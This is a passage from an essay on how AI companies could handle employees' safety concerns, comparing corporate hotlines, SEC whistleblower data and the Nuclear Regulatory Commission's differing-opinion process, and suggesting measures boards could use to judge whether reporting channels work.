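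This result may not carry over to AI safety. Typical reports concern theft, harassment or manipulated accounts. An investigator can often establish whether someone took money, but may not be able to tell whether a model would otherwise have answered ten questions it refused. Lawsuits are also frequent enough to count, whereas a company could misjudge a weapons test for years before anything happened. The professors, quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*, found that fast-growing companies were less likely to use their reporting systems actively. That is discouraging for AI developers, because few companies have ever grown as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic.

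Welch wrote in Security Magazine that second-hand reports had turned out to be more valuable and credible than people used to think. A report from an employee who has only heard about a flaw over lunch might therefore be worth investigating, even though California law would probably not protect the employee for making it.

Some companies give much larger estimates of what their hotlines achieve. AIWI cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, a firm that sells whistleblowing software. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the loss. But companies can count only the losses they know about, so fraud that stays hidden doesn't lower the share credited to those channels.

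### Why so many SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first

Three-quarters of the people who had received whistleblower awards from the SEC had first tried to raise their concerns inside their organisations, according to the agency's 2021 report to Congress, as cited by AIWI. They usually went to a manager, the compliance department or an official channel.

This is decent evidence that people try their employer first, even when a large reward is available elsewhere, and it supports putting effort into internal channels. If AI staff behave the same way, most serious concerns will reach their employer before a regulator.

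Data on SEC whistleblower award recipients can't show how often internal reports fail. Someone whose manager fixed the problem had no reason to go to the SEC, so they don't appear among the recipients. Suppose 1,000 people report fraud internally, 950 get a proper response, and 50 go to the SEC. All 50 will say the company ignored them, although the channel worked 95% of the time. The SEC would see the same 50 people if only 60 had reported internally and the channel had failed 50 of them. Award recipients are also an unusual group, because the SEC pays only when a case succeeds. In the 2021 fiscal year, it received more than 12,000 tips and paid 108 people.

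### A process designed for technical disagreement

Nuclear regulation is a closer comparison, because its engineers often disagree about a risk without accusing anyone of misconduct. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who thinks the agency has taken the wrong technical position can file a "differing professional opinion". The agency appoints a small panel of people who weren't involved in the decision, normally including one from a list the employee proposes. The panel writes a report, and a senior manager decides. The employee can appeal to a higher official, and the agency can publish the file afterwards if the employee agrees.

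Michael Peck, formerly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that important equipment could withstand the shaking that nearby faults might cause. The agency panel that reviewed his filing disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. Outsiders can read his argument and the agency's answer and judge who was right, which they cannot do for a safety concern that OpenAI's Compliance team has closed.

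In a 2018 internal NRC study of reprisal and fear, some employees who had submitted differing views said their careers had suffered for it. So even a formal procedure with an independent panel, in an agency whose purpose is safety, didn't convince everyone that dissent was safe. The study is also evidence that an organisation can ask its own dissenters how it treated them. No AI developer is known to have published a similar study.

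One of the evaluator's main problems at OpenAI is that the experts Compliance consults may be the people she disagrees with. An NRC-style panel would help with this, because she could propose a biologist from another team as a member. It would help less with her deadline, since Peck's case took more than a year. An AI company would need a shorter version for pending launches, perhaps with two reviewers and three days. The NRC also has no product to sell, so its managers lose less by agreeing with a dissenter than managers at an AI company would.

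### What happens to people who report

Outsiders don't know how many people report concerns at AI companies, so they can't estimate how often the companies punish people for reporting. The public record consists of individual disputes. AIWI has reviewed six named whistleblowers, whose cases lasted years, and found sixteen more cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders took AI safety concerns to journalists anonymously. That so many stayed anonymous suggests they expected trouble. But such a review includes only cases that became public, so it misses employees whose managers thanked them and reran the test, as well as those who quietly missed a promotion.

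The Future of Life Institute's record of incidents has the same problem, and few of its cases involve risk assessment. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she had opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company gave sexual discrimination as the reason, which she denies. Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee in London, claimed that the company had punished her for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct, and a tribunal dismissed all her claims. Meta got an arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The record ends before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

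The institute found no reported incidents at Anthropic since the summer of 2025, and none at all at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Its reviewers disagreed about how to treat the last three companies. The absence of reported incidents could mean that people raised concerns without suffering for it, or that nobody raised any.

Surveys from other industries at least have large samples. In research by EY, four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation after an issue was reported or had seen someone else suffer for reporting one, compared with 17% of employees. Directors hear about cases from across the company, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they face more retaliation themselves, but it suggests that many boards already know retaliation happens.

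### What a board could measure

Directors can't tell from a low number of reports alone whether their company's channel works, because there may have been few problems or staff may have left many unreported. Suppose two developers each receive reports of four faulty tests in a year, but one had five faulty tests and the other had forty. The second company's staff missed or concealed nine out of ten problems, yet its directors see the same number of reports as the first company's.

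Some executives misread the number of internal reports. Compliance officers told researchers on the NAVEX study that many leadership teams had a "goal" of zero reports. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* points out that a company can easily reach zero by not telling anyone about the hotline. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a high count can mean management is trying to deal with problems early. That seems partly right, but forty complaints about rushed tests in one quarter might also mean that the company is rushing its tests.

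A board could better interpret the number of reports by estimating how many problems there were to report. For example, an auditor might check twenty randomly chosen tests and find serious flaws in five. If staff had already reported four of those flaws, the channel is probably working. If they had reported only one, the channel probably isn't working, or staff aren't noticing the flaws. An estimate based on five flaws would be rough, but it would be more informative than the number of reports alone, and it wouldn't require staff to admit that they were afraid to report.

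Time to resolution is easy to measure, but an average doesn't show whether complaints were resolved in time to matter. If the average is 20 days, a typical answer would come too late for an employee whose model launches in ten. The board could instead ask what share of complaints about a pending launch were answered before the launch.

The share of reports upheld could exclude justified complaints about weak tests that broke no rule. Directors would learn more from the number of reports that led to a repeated test, a correction or a changed decision.

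Effects on reporters' careers are the hardest to track. A board could compare the share of named reporters who leave or miss a promotion within two years with the share of similar colleagues who do. Suppose six people report under their own names in a year, two of them leave, and 15% of their colleagues leave over the same period. The reporters' rate is more than twice as high, but even if they were no more likely to leave than their colleagues, there would be about a 22% chance of two or more leaving. The board would need several years of data, and it should also interview the people who left. The comparison would not cover anonymous reporters.

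The directors could also ask staff whether they are afraid to raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise them without fear. It would help to break the results down by team, as far as anonymity allows, because a good average can hide a testing team that is afraid to speak up.

A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. None of the nine developers in the institute's index does so. Some may collect the numbers privately, since a zero in the index means only that the institute found no information. The institute names Microsoft, which it doesn't grade, among the large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Microsoft builds AI models, but its figures also cover its large software and cloud businesses, so they can't show how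 it handles a complaint about a dangerous-capability test.
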